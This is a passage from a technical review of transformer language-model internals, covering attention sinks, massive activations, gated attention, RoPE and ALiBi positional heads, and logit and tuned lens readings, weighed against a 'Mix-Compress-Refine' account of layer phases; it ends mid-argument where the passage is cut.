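The middle layers may still mix tokens, although mixing scores fall sharply after the early layers and sink rates approach 1. These two results are the best evidence for a halt, but a head can count as a sink while still attending to other tokens. The mixing scores also fall only to between 0.3 and 0.4, whereas a complete halt through sinks would bring them close to zero. For example, if a token late in a 1,000-token text gives BOS 70% of its attention and spreads the rest evenly over the other tokens, its attention row has an entropy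 of 2.68, or 0.39 of the maximum. So if the reported scores are fractions of the maximum, the middle layers could still give nearly a third of their attention to content tokens.

Li's figures for Llama 3 8B are similar. On 128-token texts, an average of 67.5% of attention went to BOS and 4.7% to the current token, which leaves about 28% for other tokens. Attention weights alone don't show how much information moves, but content tokens have much larger value vectors than BOS, so their share of a head's output is probably larger than their share of its attention.

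*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured contributions to the output instead. The researchers collected cases where a model chose a wrong token and traced the difference in score between that token and a correct alternative back through the layers. For the last token in the text, they separated the contribution of other content tokens from that of the token's own vector. These two shares add up to one because the calculation treats BOS separately.

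In Qwen3 0.6B, which has 28 layers, other tokens accounted for about 0.27 of the total in the first nine layers, 0.51 in the middle ten and 0.49 in the last nine. The middle ten run from 32% to 68% of depth, well inside the phase where mixing has supposedly stopped. The influence of BOS also grew with depth, so sinks can strengthen while content tokens continue to exchange information.

In one example, a prompt asked the model to repeat a request and then suggest names in double angle brackets, but the model began its answer with "First", a word from the instructions. In layer 16 (counting from zero), the contribution of an opening bracket in the prompt rose from 6.7 to 14.0 as the bracket gathered relevance from earlier words, including "brackets". The last token then drew on "First" in layers 18, 20 and 23, and on the bracket in layers 22 and 24. Nearly all of this exchange took place in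 the first 85% of the model's depth.

The averages come from only 23 failures of one small model, and Tan and colleagues chose cases that a simpler attribution to the input words had not explained. The difference between the middle and late layers is too small to establish a peak in the middle. The low early figure is consistent with early mixing because it covers only the last token, while much early mixing joins word pieces elsewhere in the text. The method may also understate how much information tokens exchange, because it drops weak links between tokens and assigns what they carried to the token's own vector.

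Attribution estimates contributions without changing the model's computation. A more direct test would replace the vectors of earlier tokens at a chosen layer and measure how much later predictions worsen. Busigin and Pinter's patching comes close to this test for one kind of information, and it showed that BLOOM-7B1 was still combining the pieces of four-token words past the halfway point. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues themselves cite a finding by Csordás and colleagues that, around the middle of the network, models shift from computation that serves future tokens to computation that serves the current one. Future tokens can use the earlier computation only through attention in later layers, so this finding implies that tokens still exchange useful information well beyond 20% of the network's depth.

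The middle layers therefore appear to mix tokens less on average, by an amount that depends on the model, the head and the text. They don't stop mixing completely, because induction heads become active when the text contains something they can use.

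## Models trained without massive activations or attention sinks

Most of the interventions described so far changed a finished model. When Li held three coordinates of Llama 3 8B fixed, its loss rose from 3.2 to 14.1. But if a model has a massive activation throughout training, its other weights adapt to it, so this damage doesn't show that every language model needs one. A better test is to train a new model whose design discourages massive activations or sinks, so that its weights can adapt to working without them. If it predicts text equally well, then good prediction doesn't require the supposed cause of the middle phase in Mix-Compress-Refine.

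### One change at a time

Sun and colleagues trained a series of Llama-style models, each with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, on 100 billion tokens of text. Each model differed from the baseline in one respect.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalisation, QK variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
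| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate for each coordinate | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024–4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Sandwich normalisation applies RMSNorm to each sublayer's output as well as its input. Apart from the effect of learned scales, this gives the output a length of √4,096, or 64, so a sublayer can add at most 64 to any coordinate. The QK variant normalises only the queries and keys, instead of the sublayer's input. DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a function that squashes each coordinate separately, so one huge coordinate can't shrink the others. The gate multiplies each coordinate of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token's vector. The last model has the baseline design, but its training loss excluded the first 1,024 positions of each text.

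All five models match the baseline's perplexity or slightly improve on it. The QK variant has almost as many sinks as the baseline but no activation above 100, the usual minimum for a massive one. The model trained on late positions has an activation ten times as large as the baseline's but far fewer sinks. Good next-token prediction therefore requires neither massive activations nor sinks, and each can occur without the other. Sun and colleagues report only one perplexity figure for each design, so the small differences are a poor basis for ranking the designs.

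The 13% sink rate may understate how often this model's heads use sinks at the positions where it learned to predict. Sun and colleagues measured every sink rate on 64-token texts, and for this model those positions never counted towards the loss. Having fewer sinks doesn't seem to make worse predictions unavoidable, though. Perplexity was worse when only positions 2,048 to 4,096 counted towards the loss, but it returned to 10.0 when the range extended to 6,144, with a sink rate of 5.8%.

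Ordinary training settings also affect massive activations and attention sinks differently. Without weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, the largest activation tripled to 12,275 while the sink rate fell to 33.8%. Sun and colleagues explain that once a few coordinates dominate a token's vector, its normalised version is already nearly constant, so making them larger has little further effect. Doubling the training data to 200 billion tokens raised the sink rate to 63.3% but halved the largest activation to 1,848. The values in the table could therefore differ in models trained for as long as the original Llama models.

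### Would the compression disappear too?

These experiments don't establish whether models trained without massive activations or attention sinks still have the three phases. Sun and colleagues averaged the sink rate over all layers and reported only the largest activation for each model. They did not measure matrix-based entropy, find the best layer for embedding tasks or check whether attention heads in late layers still develop sharp attention patterns.

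The largest activation alone doesn't determine the entropy, which depends on how long the first token's vector is compared with the others. For example, a text might have 64 tokens whose vectors are roughly perpendicular, with every coordinate of size 1 except the one in the first token's vector that holds the largest activation. Normalised entropy would then be about 0.04 with the baseline's activation of 3,818, 0.65 with sandwich normalisation's 520 and almost 1 with the QK variant's 92. Sandwich normalisation would therefore leave a shallow valley and the QK variant almost none. But if the other coordinates had a size of 0.1, an activation of 92 would still reduce the entropy to 0.36.

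### How a gate replaces the sink

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, studied gates in more detail. Their basic gate changes a head's output as follows:

gated output = output ⊙ sigmoid(x · W)

Here x is the current token's normalised vector, W is a learned matrix and the sigmoid turns each entry into a number between 0 and 1. A head can therefore shut off its output without attending to BOS.

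The models have 15 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active for any one token, and were trained on 400 billion tokens. The table gives the share of attention that goes to the first token, averaged over layers and heads. The activation column gives the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers.

| Gate | First-token attention | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
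| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| On each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| On the output, same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

The last row shows most directly that the sink serves to turn heads off. Its gate can't go below 0.5, so it can never turn a head off, and the model kept nearly all its sinks. Gates that ignore the input or apply to all heads together also left much of the sink in place. Sun and colleagues found the same with fixed gates, which left the sink rate at 41% to 44%. The models lost their sinks only when each head had another way to switch off depending on the text.

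Qiu and colleagues also measured the average absolute value of the attention outputs. In the gated model, it was 0.71 before gating and 0.05 after, close to the value in the model without gates. Both models therefore produce attention outputs of about the same size, the ungated one by attending to a token with little content and the gated one by multiplying the result by a small number. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the gate filters out irrelevant information much as a sink does.

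The value gate reduced massive activations almost as much as the output gate did, but the first token still received 29.7% of attention. The value gate depends on the token that supplies the information, so it can suppress the first token's contribution but can't turn off a head for a particular query. Sinks are therefore still useful, but a massive activation is no longer needed to make the first token's value vector small. This fits the earlier finding that sinks can persist without massive activations if something else removes the sink token's value.

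Part of the gate's benefit does not depend on removing sinks, since the gate that stays above 0.5 kept its sinks and still achieved almost half of the full improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute this part to the nonlinearity the gate adds between the value and output matrices, which otherwise act as a single linear map. Extra parameters explain little of the improvement, since a gate with one number per head added only 1.6 million parameters and still reached a perplexity of 5.79.

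In the model without the output gate, the sixth layer's MLP produces the massive activation, and strong sinks begin at the same layer. With the gate, no layer has a strong sink, and the largest activations grow gradually with depth. In one layer, the gate cut attention to the first token from 83% to 4%. But the final layer attends to individual tokens even more sharply with the gate than without it. So, at least in this model, sharp attention in the final layer doesn't depend on an earlier phase dominated by sinks.

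Perplexity also doesn't reflect some effects of removing sinks. Qiu and colleagues extended the context length of models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and tested them on RULER, a set of long-context tasks. At 32,000 tokens, the gated model scored 79.8 and the ungated one 79.5. After the researchers rescaled the position encoding to extend the context further, to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suggest that sinks adapt badly to the rescaled positions, but offer no rigorous explanation.

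### What happens to the middle phase

*Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* compares depth profiles across all layers of models with about 450 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens. The baseline shows the three phases, and its attention entropy rises again as the sinks fade in the last layers.

Besides gated attention, the study tests models that give later layers direct access to early information. ResFormer blends the first layer's value vectors into those of every later layer. ExoFormer takes its early information from a separate set of projections of the input embeddings and blends it into the queries, keys, values and gates of every layer:

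mixed = λ₁ · Norm(early projection) + λ₂ · current projection

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are learned. The table shows each measurement averaged over all layers, and similarity is the mean cosine similarity between different tokens.

| Model | First-token attention | Token similarity | Components for 99% of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.8% | 0.54 | 839 | 14.79 |
| Gated attention | 0.9% | 0.63 | 880 | 14.64 |
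| ResFormer | 2.1% | 0.66 | 854 | 14.32 |
| ExoFormer | 0.8% | 0.57 | 890 | 14.13 |

The component count is the number of perpendicular directions, out of a possible 1,024, needed to capture 99% of the variation among the token vectors. It drops sharply in the baseline's middle layers, drops less sharply in ResFormer's, and shows no clear dip in the gated models. The paper concludes that gates and mixing replace an abrupt filtering phase with gradual filtering throughout the network.

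However, variance, like matrix-based entropy, gives long vectors far more weight than short ones. If the calculation includes the first token's vector, a gate that removes that token's massive activation would flatten the valley even if the content tokens stayed the same. The paper doesn't say whether the calculation leaves this token out.

The similarity scores depend only on direction, so one long vector can't dominate them. They rise when the sinks disappear, from 0.54 in the baseline to 0.63 with gates and 0.66 in ResFormer. This rise would be expected if sinks help keep tokens distinct. Yet both models predict text better than the baseline, so the extra similarity apparently does no harm at this scale.

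The paper also uses similarity to locate the start of refinement. In each model, similarity rises, dips, rises again and finally falls, and the paper takes the dip as the starting point. By this definition, refinement occupies about a third of the baseline's layers and two-thirds of ExoFormer's, while Mix-Compress-Refine assigns it only the last 15% of layers. The larger share in ExoFormer may reflect a real change in how it uses its layers, but the similarity curve alone can't show that those layers are refining a prediction.

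Removing the early projections from a trained ExoFormer reduced the component count in its last layer from about 890 to 321, and token similarity peaked at 93%. The paper interprets this as evidence that the projections had taken over keeping tokens distinct. As with other changes to a trained model, the result is limited because ExoFormer had learned to rely on those projections.

### A built-in alternative to the sink

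OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models give each attention head a learned sink logit b, an extra score that doesn't belong to any token:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ))

Here sᵢⱼ is the usual score between query i and key j. The weights on real tokens no longer have to add to one. If b is 5 and 100 tokens each score 0, about 60% of the attention goes to no token. If their scores fall to −3, the share rises to 97%. So a head could do nothing without attending to BOS, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that BOS sinks still appear, particularly in the middle layers.

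The attention sinks in gpt-oss 20B strengthen and weaken from one layer to the next. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute this to the model alternating between layers that can attend to the whole text and layers that can attend only to a nearby window. In the windowed layers, a token can't attend to BOS if BOS is outside its window.

They suggest that BOS sinks remain because the sink logit has no value vector, so it can absorb attention but adds nothing to a head's output. BOS can supply the same small vector every time and so act as a constant bias. They haven't tested this explanation by training a version with a learned value. Another possibility is that a BOS key allows more control, because its score can vary with the query while the sink logit b stays fixed.

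### BERT and Mamba

Models with other architectures provide weaker evidence because they differ from decoder-only transformers in many ways. Skean and colleagues found that neither BERT nor Mamba has Pythia's deep entropy valley.

The position of the normalisation could explain BERT's result. BERT normalises after each sublayer (post-norm), which gives all its token vectors roughly the same length. In a text of 100 tokens, each vector then holds only about 1% of the total squared length, so a single long vector couldn't lower the entropy. The entropy could still fall if the token vectors pointed in similar directions. Skean and colleagues attribute the result to BERT's ability to see the whole text at once, but their comparison can't separate that from the effect of post-norm.

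Mamba has no softmax attention, so its layers don't have to distribute weights that add up to one. Its input-dependent running state resembles a gate more than an attention sink, and a flat entropy curve would be consistent with results from gated transformers. But Skean and colleagues don't report token norms for Mamba, and the entropy curve alone can't establish whether Mamba lacks massive activations.

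Intermediate layers nevertheless gave better embeddings than the final layer in all three architectures, by 2% to 16% on average. Middle layers can therefore be useful without a deep entropy valley. They don't need autoregressive training either, since BERT has the same advantage without it. Architecture and training still matter, because four image models without autoregressive training kept improving through their last layer.

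### A functional phase or a by-product of pre-norm?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues see the middle phase as part of how a transformer organises its computation, while Sun and colleagues consider the overlap between massive activations and sinks a side effect of pre-norm design.

The two groups disagree less about whether massive activations and attention sinks have a function. According to the conference version of Sun and colleagues' paper, *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, massive activations act as hidden parameters that stay the same across layers, while sinks adjust individual heads and favour nearby text. Sun and colleagues call the overlap between the two an artefact, meaning that a model can perform these roles separately or replace them.

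Supporters of the functional view can reply that sinks may perform a necessary function that gates can also perform. The matching output sizes in Qiu and colleagues' models support this, as does the finding that sinks persist when a gate can't close.

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) extends the argument from sinks to large values in the residual stream. It proposes that both work through normalisation to rescale everything else. For example, if a vector has 4,096 coordinates, each of size 1, raising one to 64 makes RMSNorm shrink the others to about 0.71. The paper reports that removing normalisation eliminates the outliers but harms performance or stability, whereas gates can do the rescaling instead without this harm.

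Sun and colleagues' DynamicTanh model shows that a model can perform well without massive activations. It has no RMSNorm to rescale the vector as a whole, its largest activation is only 153, and its perplexity is slightly better than the baseline's. However, final perplexity is a poor measure of stability during training. Qiu and colleagues found that gates allowed higher learning rates, and suggest that smaller activations may be the reason. But when they simply capped sublayer outputs at 300 or 100, training still failed to converge at the high learning rate, so large values in the residual stream can't be the only source of instability.

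The best support for the by-product view comes from the models that keep their sinks but lose most of the massive activation. If large values and compression were needed to control mixing, the sandwich QK model should predict worse than the baseline, and it doesn't. The view is also compatible with gpt-oss, because a pre-norm model may produce a massive first token anyway and then use that token's convenient key even when the model has a sink logit. This explanation remains a conjecture until someone trains gpt-oss with a different normalisation.

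On present evidence, turning attention heads off is a real function, and the sink is one way to do it. The massive activation looks more like the way pre-norm models usually build the sink than a function in its own right. The evidence that compression is a separate function is weaker still, because none of these experiments removes the compression of the content tokens while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged.

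## Positional attention heads in the late layers

According to Mix-Compress-Refine, many heads switch from attending to the BOS token to sharp positional patterns in the last 15% of depth, as token norms become more similar. Heads with positional patterns exist in the late layers of several models, but some also appear much earlier, and there is little evidence that the late ones improve the prediction.

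### Telling positional heads from sinks

An identity head attends from each token to itself, and a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it. The table shows each row of the attention matrix for a perfect version of these heads on "Thanks for all the", with a sink on the first token for comparison.

| Attending token | Identity head | Previous-token head | Sink head |
|---|---|---|---|
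| Thanks | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| for | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| all | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| the | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 0 |

All three heads have a mixing score of 0, so a low score in the late layers can't show whether positional heads have replaced the sinks.

To separate the two, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use a sink-versus-identity index:

index = B / (B + D)

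B is the average of the matrix's first column (the sink score), and D is the average of its diagonal. On a 1,000-token text, a perfect sink has an index of 0.999 and a perfect identity head has an index of 0.001. A head that divides its attention equally between BOS and the current token scores about 0.5.

The index alone is misleading for previous-token heads. On the same text, a perfect one has a B of 0.002 and a D of 0.001, which gives an index of 0.67, a value that suggests a moderate sink. But the sum B + D is only 0.003, so the head hardly attends to either place. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues plot the index against this sum for every head. A head that spreads its attention evenly also has a low sum, about 0.015, so the mixing score is needed to distinguish it from a previous-token head.

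### How RoPE lets a head prefer one distance

RoPE rotates queries and keys in pairs of coordinates, each pair at its own speed. Pair m turns by

gₘ = 10,000^(−2(m−1)/dₖ) radians per token

where dₖ is the length of the key. The first pair turns by 1 radian (57 degrees) per token, and the last by about 0.0001. For two tokens r places apart, the pair contributes

‖q‖ ‖k‖ cos(gₘ · r − φ)

to the score. Here q and k are the two-coordinate pieces of the query and key, and φ is the angle between them before rotation.

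Suppose a head gives every token the same query and the same key, so that content has no influence. In each pair, both pieces have a length of 3 and point the same way (φ = 0). With 256 coordinates per head, as in Gemma 7B, the contributions are:

| Distance | First pair | Second pair | Last pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 4.86 | 5.38 | 9.00 |
| 2 | −3.75 | −2.58 | 9.00 |
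| 3 | −8.91 | −8.45 | 9.00 |
| 6 | 8.64 | 6.89 | 9.00 |

If the head used only the first pair and the scores were not scaled as usual, "the" would give 98% of its attention to itself. Setting φ to 1 radian moves the peak to a distance of 1. This turns the identity head into a previous-token head, and the token before "the" receives 97% of the attention.

One pair completes a full turn roughly every six tokens, so it can't pick out a single distance in a longer text. In the identity head, a token six places back would receive 70% as much attention as the current one. Adding the second pair, which turns slightly more slowly, reduces that to 8%. Longer queries and keys sharpen the preference further. The last pair hardly changes over thousands of tokens, so it is suited to comparing content at any distance.

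Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, proved that a RoPE head can make either pattern as sharp as required for any fixed text length, but that a single head without position information can't. Their counterexample is BOS followed by the same token twice. Both copies have the same key, so the last token must give them equal attention, at most half each.

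That proof concerns a head in isolation, such as one in the first layer. In a deeper layer, the two copies may have different vectors because the causal mask let them attend to different tokens in earlier layers. A stack of layers could therefore, in principle, produce positional heads without any position encoding.

### Where positional heads appear

Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of each pair in the queries and keys of every layer to find out which pairs Gemma 7B relies on. The slow pairs were longest throughout the model, but the first and last layers made the most use of the fast ones. The first layer contains an identity head and a previous-token head, and the last layer contains another identity head.

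The late identity head works much like the example above. One token's score with itself was 96.5 out of a possible 112.4, while its score with the previous token was 32.5. Llama 3.1 8B also has an identity head in its last layer.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues illustrate the full sequence with three heads from Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers. Counting from zero, the layer 0 head attends broadly, the layer 16 head is a sink, and the layer 23 head has a sharp positional pattern. These three heads were selected as examples, so they don't show how common each type is. In the plot of all heads, strong sinks become more frequent with depth, while identity heads and sink-identity hybrids appear in both the middle and late layers. Positional heads seem to appear alongside sinks more than they replace them.

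Like Barbero and colleagues, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues find identity heads in both the early and late layers of Gemma 7B. They attribute this to the model's unusual token norms, which are high from the start. But similar norms across tokens can't be enough to cause this, because most models also lack a dominant BOS vector in their earliest layers, and attention there is mostly broad.

Other surveys give less support to a late change. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) looked for heads with clear roles in three small models and found one exceptionally selective previous-token head in each. The head was in layer 5 of Pythia 410M, about a quarter of the way up, and in layers 3 and 6 of the other two models, which have 12 layers each. All three are well before the supposed refinement phase.

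*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) classified the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral 7B on passages from four novels. Of the attention that did not go to sinks, 7.2% went to the current token and 8.1% to the previous one. Very few heads were pure examples of any type, but 214 gave more attention to the previous token than to any other category, and 69 gave the most to the current token.

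Oskin reports that this mix hardly changes with depth. Attention to the current token and the 64 before it made up 48% to 57% of the non-sink total in every group of layers. This is evidence against a general shift to local attention in the late layers, but this share would stay the same if late heads moved their attention within that span, such as from a token 30 places back to the current one.

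### The Bloom exception

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues find that the mixing score stays low in the late layers of every model they compare except Bloom 1.7B, which returns to broader mixing. Citing Barbero and colleagues, they explain that Bloom can't produce positional patterns because it lacks RoPE, which the other models all use.

However, the impossibility proof applies to heads with no position information, and Bloom's heads do have it. Bloom's ALiBi scheme gives each head a fixed slope m and subtracts m · r from the score of a token r places back. Bloom 1.7B has 16 heads per layer, with slopes from 0.71 in the first head to 0.004 in the last.

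If all the content scores are equal, the head with the steepest slope gives about 51% of its attention to the current token and 25% to the previous one. The head with the shallowest slope gives the current token only 0.4% in a long text. Neither head can sharpen its focus on nearby tokens by lengthening its queries and keys, as a RoPE head can, because its slope is fixed. ALiBi also always gives more attention to the nearer of two tokens with equal content scores, so a previous-token head would need content scores that outweigh the penalty. ALiBi therefore makes sharp positional heads difficult to form, which supports a weaker version of the explanation.

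The slopes also affect which Bloom heads can become sinks. Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, found that 36% of the heads in Bloom 1.7B attend mostly to BOS, and that most of these are in the upper half by head number. The paper's formula gives the high-numbered heads the shallowest slopes, which allow them to attend to a distant BOS token. At 1,000 tokens, the penalty is about 4 for the last head and 707 for the first. Schallon instead attributes the pattern to steep distance penalties, which contradicts the formula.

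This suggests why mixing might return at the end of Bloom. When a shallow head stops attending to BOS, its position bias barely confines it to nearby tokens. We can't confirm this from Bloom alone, because it also differs from the RoPE models in its training data and tokenizer. A fair test would be to train two models that differ only in position encoding and compare their late layers.

### What an identity head might do

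An identity head brings in no information from other tokens, so its purpose is unclear. Barbero and colleagues compare it to a residual connection and suggest it may even be a training "bug". Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that it is a "local signal booster". Like a sink, it avoids mixing, but it writes the token's own value vector to the residual stream, whereas a sink writes almost nothing.

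A head that attends mostly to BOS, the sink token, writes less than one that attends mostly to the current token, but its output is not negligible. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) found that the sink token's value vector is typically 5% to 30% as long as an ordinary token's. If an ordinary value vector has a length of 10 and a head gives 95% of its attention to the current token, that token contributes a vector of length 9.5 or so to the head's output. With the same share of attention, BOS contributes one of length 0.5 to 2.9.

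An identity head with a large output doesn't necessarily strengthen the features already in the token's vector. Its value and output matrices together apply one linear map to the normalised vector. If the map turns a feature direction u into 0.5u, the head boosts that feature. If it produces −0.5u, the head weakens the feature, and if it produces some other direction, the head writes a different feature. The attention pattern is the same in all three cases, so testing the booster hypothesis requires examining these matrices or the head's output.

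### Do late positional heads improve the prediction?

The model's next-token prediction improves over the same layers, but the MLPs or other heads could be causing this. A direct test would be to remove the positional heads in the last 15% of layers and compare the change in prediction loss with the change from removing the same number of other late heads. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ablate only massive activations, so they don't report this test.

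Similar tests exist for early layers. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) identifies 20 directions in which a group of early heads writes information about position. Removing these directions from the heads' output raised the loss by 0.0117 nats, compared with 0.0011 for 20 random directions. The increase was largest, at 0.028, for tokens inside numbers. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) trained a six-layer RoPE model on a synthetic task. Accuracy collapsed when one first-layer head was removed but barely changed when any other was.

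*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) provides indirect evidence about late positional heads. It reports that a 32-layer Llama 3 model added three-digit numbers almost as accurately with all attention switched off after layer 16, so the late positional heads can't have been necessary for those sums. However, the test included only problems that the intact model answered correctly, and ordinary text may require attention in the late layers even if addition doesn't.

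Oskin tested whether the tokens that heads attend to help forecast the next word. One forecasting rule, for example, copied whatever had followed the attended token. For the heads that attended most to the current or previous token, such rules added almost nothing to a simple word-based forecast. These heads could still act as boosters, strengthening features in the token's vector without pointing to the next word.

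Retraining gives stronger evidence that models can work without sharp positional heads. Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models with rotation switched off for some of the pairs, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia and on FlanV2, a collection of instruction-following examples.

| Pairs without rotation | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| Slowest quarter | 4.441 | 6.442 |
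| Fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| All | 4.859 | 6.643 |

Without the fastest quarter of pairs, the fastest remaining pair turns by only 0.1 radians per token. In the worked example, its contribution would fall from 9 to 8.96 at a distance of 1, so a sharp positional head would need much longer queries and keys. Perplexity still hardly changed, but Barbero and colleagues don't report whether these models formed positional heads anyway. The removal also affected every layer, so the result is weak evidence about late heads in particular.

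Zhai (2026), in *Exclusive Self Attention*, prevented heads from writing a token's own value at all. If y is a head's output for a token and v is that token's value vector, the modified output is

z = y − (y · v) v / ‖v‖²

For a perfect identity head, y equals v and z is zero. In an ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters, the similarity between y and v tended to rise with depth, which fits the idea that later layers have more identity-like heads. But models trained with the modification in every layer had lower loss at all three sizes tested. Their average accuracy on eight tasks was also higher, by 0.26 points for the smallest model, 1.03 for the middle one and 1.36 for the largest.

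These models predicted better, which suggests that boosting a token's own value isn't essential. They may have learned to do the same work in their MLPs, which receive the token's vector directly. The modification also gives heads a new way to switch off, because attending to the current token now adds nothing. But Zhai found that the advantage remained when models with and without the modification had learned sink tokens, which also let heads switch off, so the new way of switching off is unlikely to explain all of the advantage.

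The rise in similarity with depth may also have another explanation. Value vectors in the same text tend to point in similar directions, so a head's output can resemble a token's own value even if the head attends to other tokens. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) proposes comparing the output with other tokens' values as well, and training a control model that removes an arbitrary direction. If the control improved as much as Zhai's models, their improvement would not depend on suppressing a token's own value.

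## How the next-token prediction forms across the layers

According to Mix-Compress-Refine, models refine their prediction in the last 15% of their layers. The logit lens and the tuned lens give a provisional prediction at every layer, so we can check when it begins to resemble the final one. This usually happens well before the last 15%, but the earliest readings depend heavily on which lens is used.

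### One text through GPT-2

The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the logit lens and applied it to the 48-layer version of GPT-2, using the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as input. After "an aut", the top reading at one stage was "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor", but later layers replaced it with the correct continuation, "oregressive". After "model with 175", where the correct word was "billion", an intermediate reading was "million", but the model's final prediction was a comma.

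In the very first layers, the top intermediate reading was a simple, plausible guess about as often as it was an unrelated word such as "Garland". Words of the right type and style came next, followed by better candidates. By the middle layers, the model's final prediction usually ranked near the top, though not always first.

Some predictions appear much later. nostalgebraist gave the model a text that begins "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter" and ends "Other times, when people say". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word became the top-ranked token only in the last few layers. The copying may have happened earlier, since an earlier layer could have fetched "plasma" in a form that the unembedding matrix can't decode. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token at an intermediate layer.

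The input token also disappears from the top of the list surprisingly fast. After a single layer, the reading resembled the final output more than the input. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, though, which is high for a vocabulary of 50,257. nostalgebraist suggests that keeping some trace of the input token may let later positions copy rare words. The logit lens's failures on BLOOM and OPT 125M show that the input token doesn't disappear this early in every model.

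### Why early readings mislead

Suppose the layers that the logit lens skips always add 3 to the score of "the", whatever the text. If "the" and one rival word each finish with a probability of 50%, a reading taken before those layers gives "the" only about 5%. The difference comes entirely from this constant, which the rest of the model is calibrated to, and not from new information about the text.

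Belrose and colleagues measured this kind of error by averaging each vocabulary item's probability over many positions, both under the lens and in the final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. For comparison, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits, although the second model is 75 times larger. Successive readings with such a large bias can't represent a belief that changes in response to evidence, because anyone who knew the bias could predict the direction of the next change.

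The tuned lens corrects such errors with its constant b. Its matrix A corrects for drift between layers in the main directions along which the token vectors vary. In Pythia 12B, two outlying coordinates appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison between layers. Once Belrose and colleagues removed them, the drift was smooth, and a lens trained on one layer usually worked on its neighbours with only a modest loss. On this measure, the representation changes gradually with depth rather than in sharp phases, though it often changes abruptly at the last layer.

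Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens relies on features that the model uses. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions from the model's vectors. The effects on the lens's output and the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89. In Pythia 160M, they compared how the same change to a layer's vectors affected the two outputs. The effects matched better in later layers, so the lens's readings are least trustworthy in early layers.

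### Common words first

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They cut Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded the lens's top prediction at each layer. They also sorted the vocabulary by frequency. The ten most common tokens, which include "the", make up about a quarter of the text.

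At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the ten most common tokens accounted for more than 75% of top readings, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Tokens outside the thousand most common accounted for about 10% of early top readings, and this share roughly quadrupled by the final layer. Gupta and colleagues estimate that later layers replace roughly 60% to 80% of early readings overall. At the first layer, about 80% of the readings from the ten most common tokens differed from the final prediction, as did nearly all those from outside the hundred most common.

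They call this pattern Guess-then-Refine. On their account, the model has gathered little context in the early layers and hasn't yet reached the factual knowledge stored in the middle MLPs, so it predicts words that are common in any text. Later layers replace these predictions as context accumulates.

The early readings are still better than random guesses. If the ten most common tokens make up a third of final predictions, choosing one of them at random would match the final prediction about 3% of the time. The early readings match it about 20% of the time, so even the first layer must provide some useful information, perhaps only which words tend to follow the current one.

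### Does the model make a guess, or does the lens?

A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final distribution. When a layer's vectors contain little information about the next token, the lens therefore matches it best by predicting common words, whether or not the model represents such a guess.

Suppose a model's final output is 40% "the" and 60% "cat" for one text, and 40% "the" and 60% "dog" for another. If an early layer's vectors are the same for both texts, the lens must produce the same distribution for both. The distribution with the lowest average KL divergence is the average of the two outputs, which gives "the" 40%, "cat" 30% and "dog" 30%. The lens's top prediction is then "the" for both texts, although the model's top prediction is "cat" for one and "dog" for the other. The constant b could produce this distribution even if nothing in the layer's vectors favoured "the".

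Gupta and colleagues made three checks on whether the lens causes the pattern:

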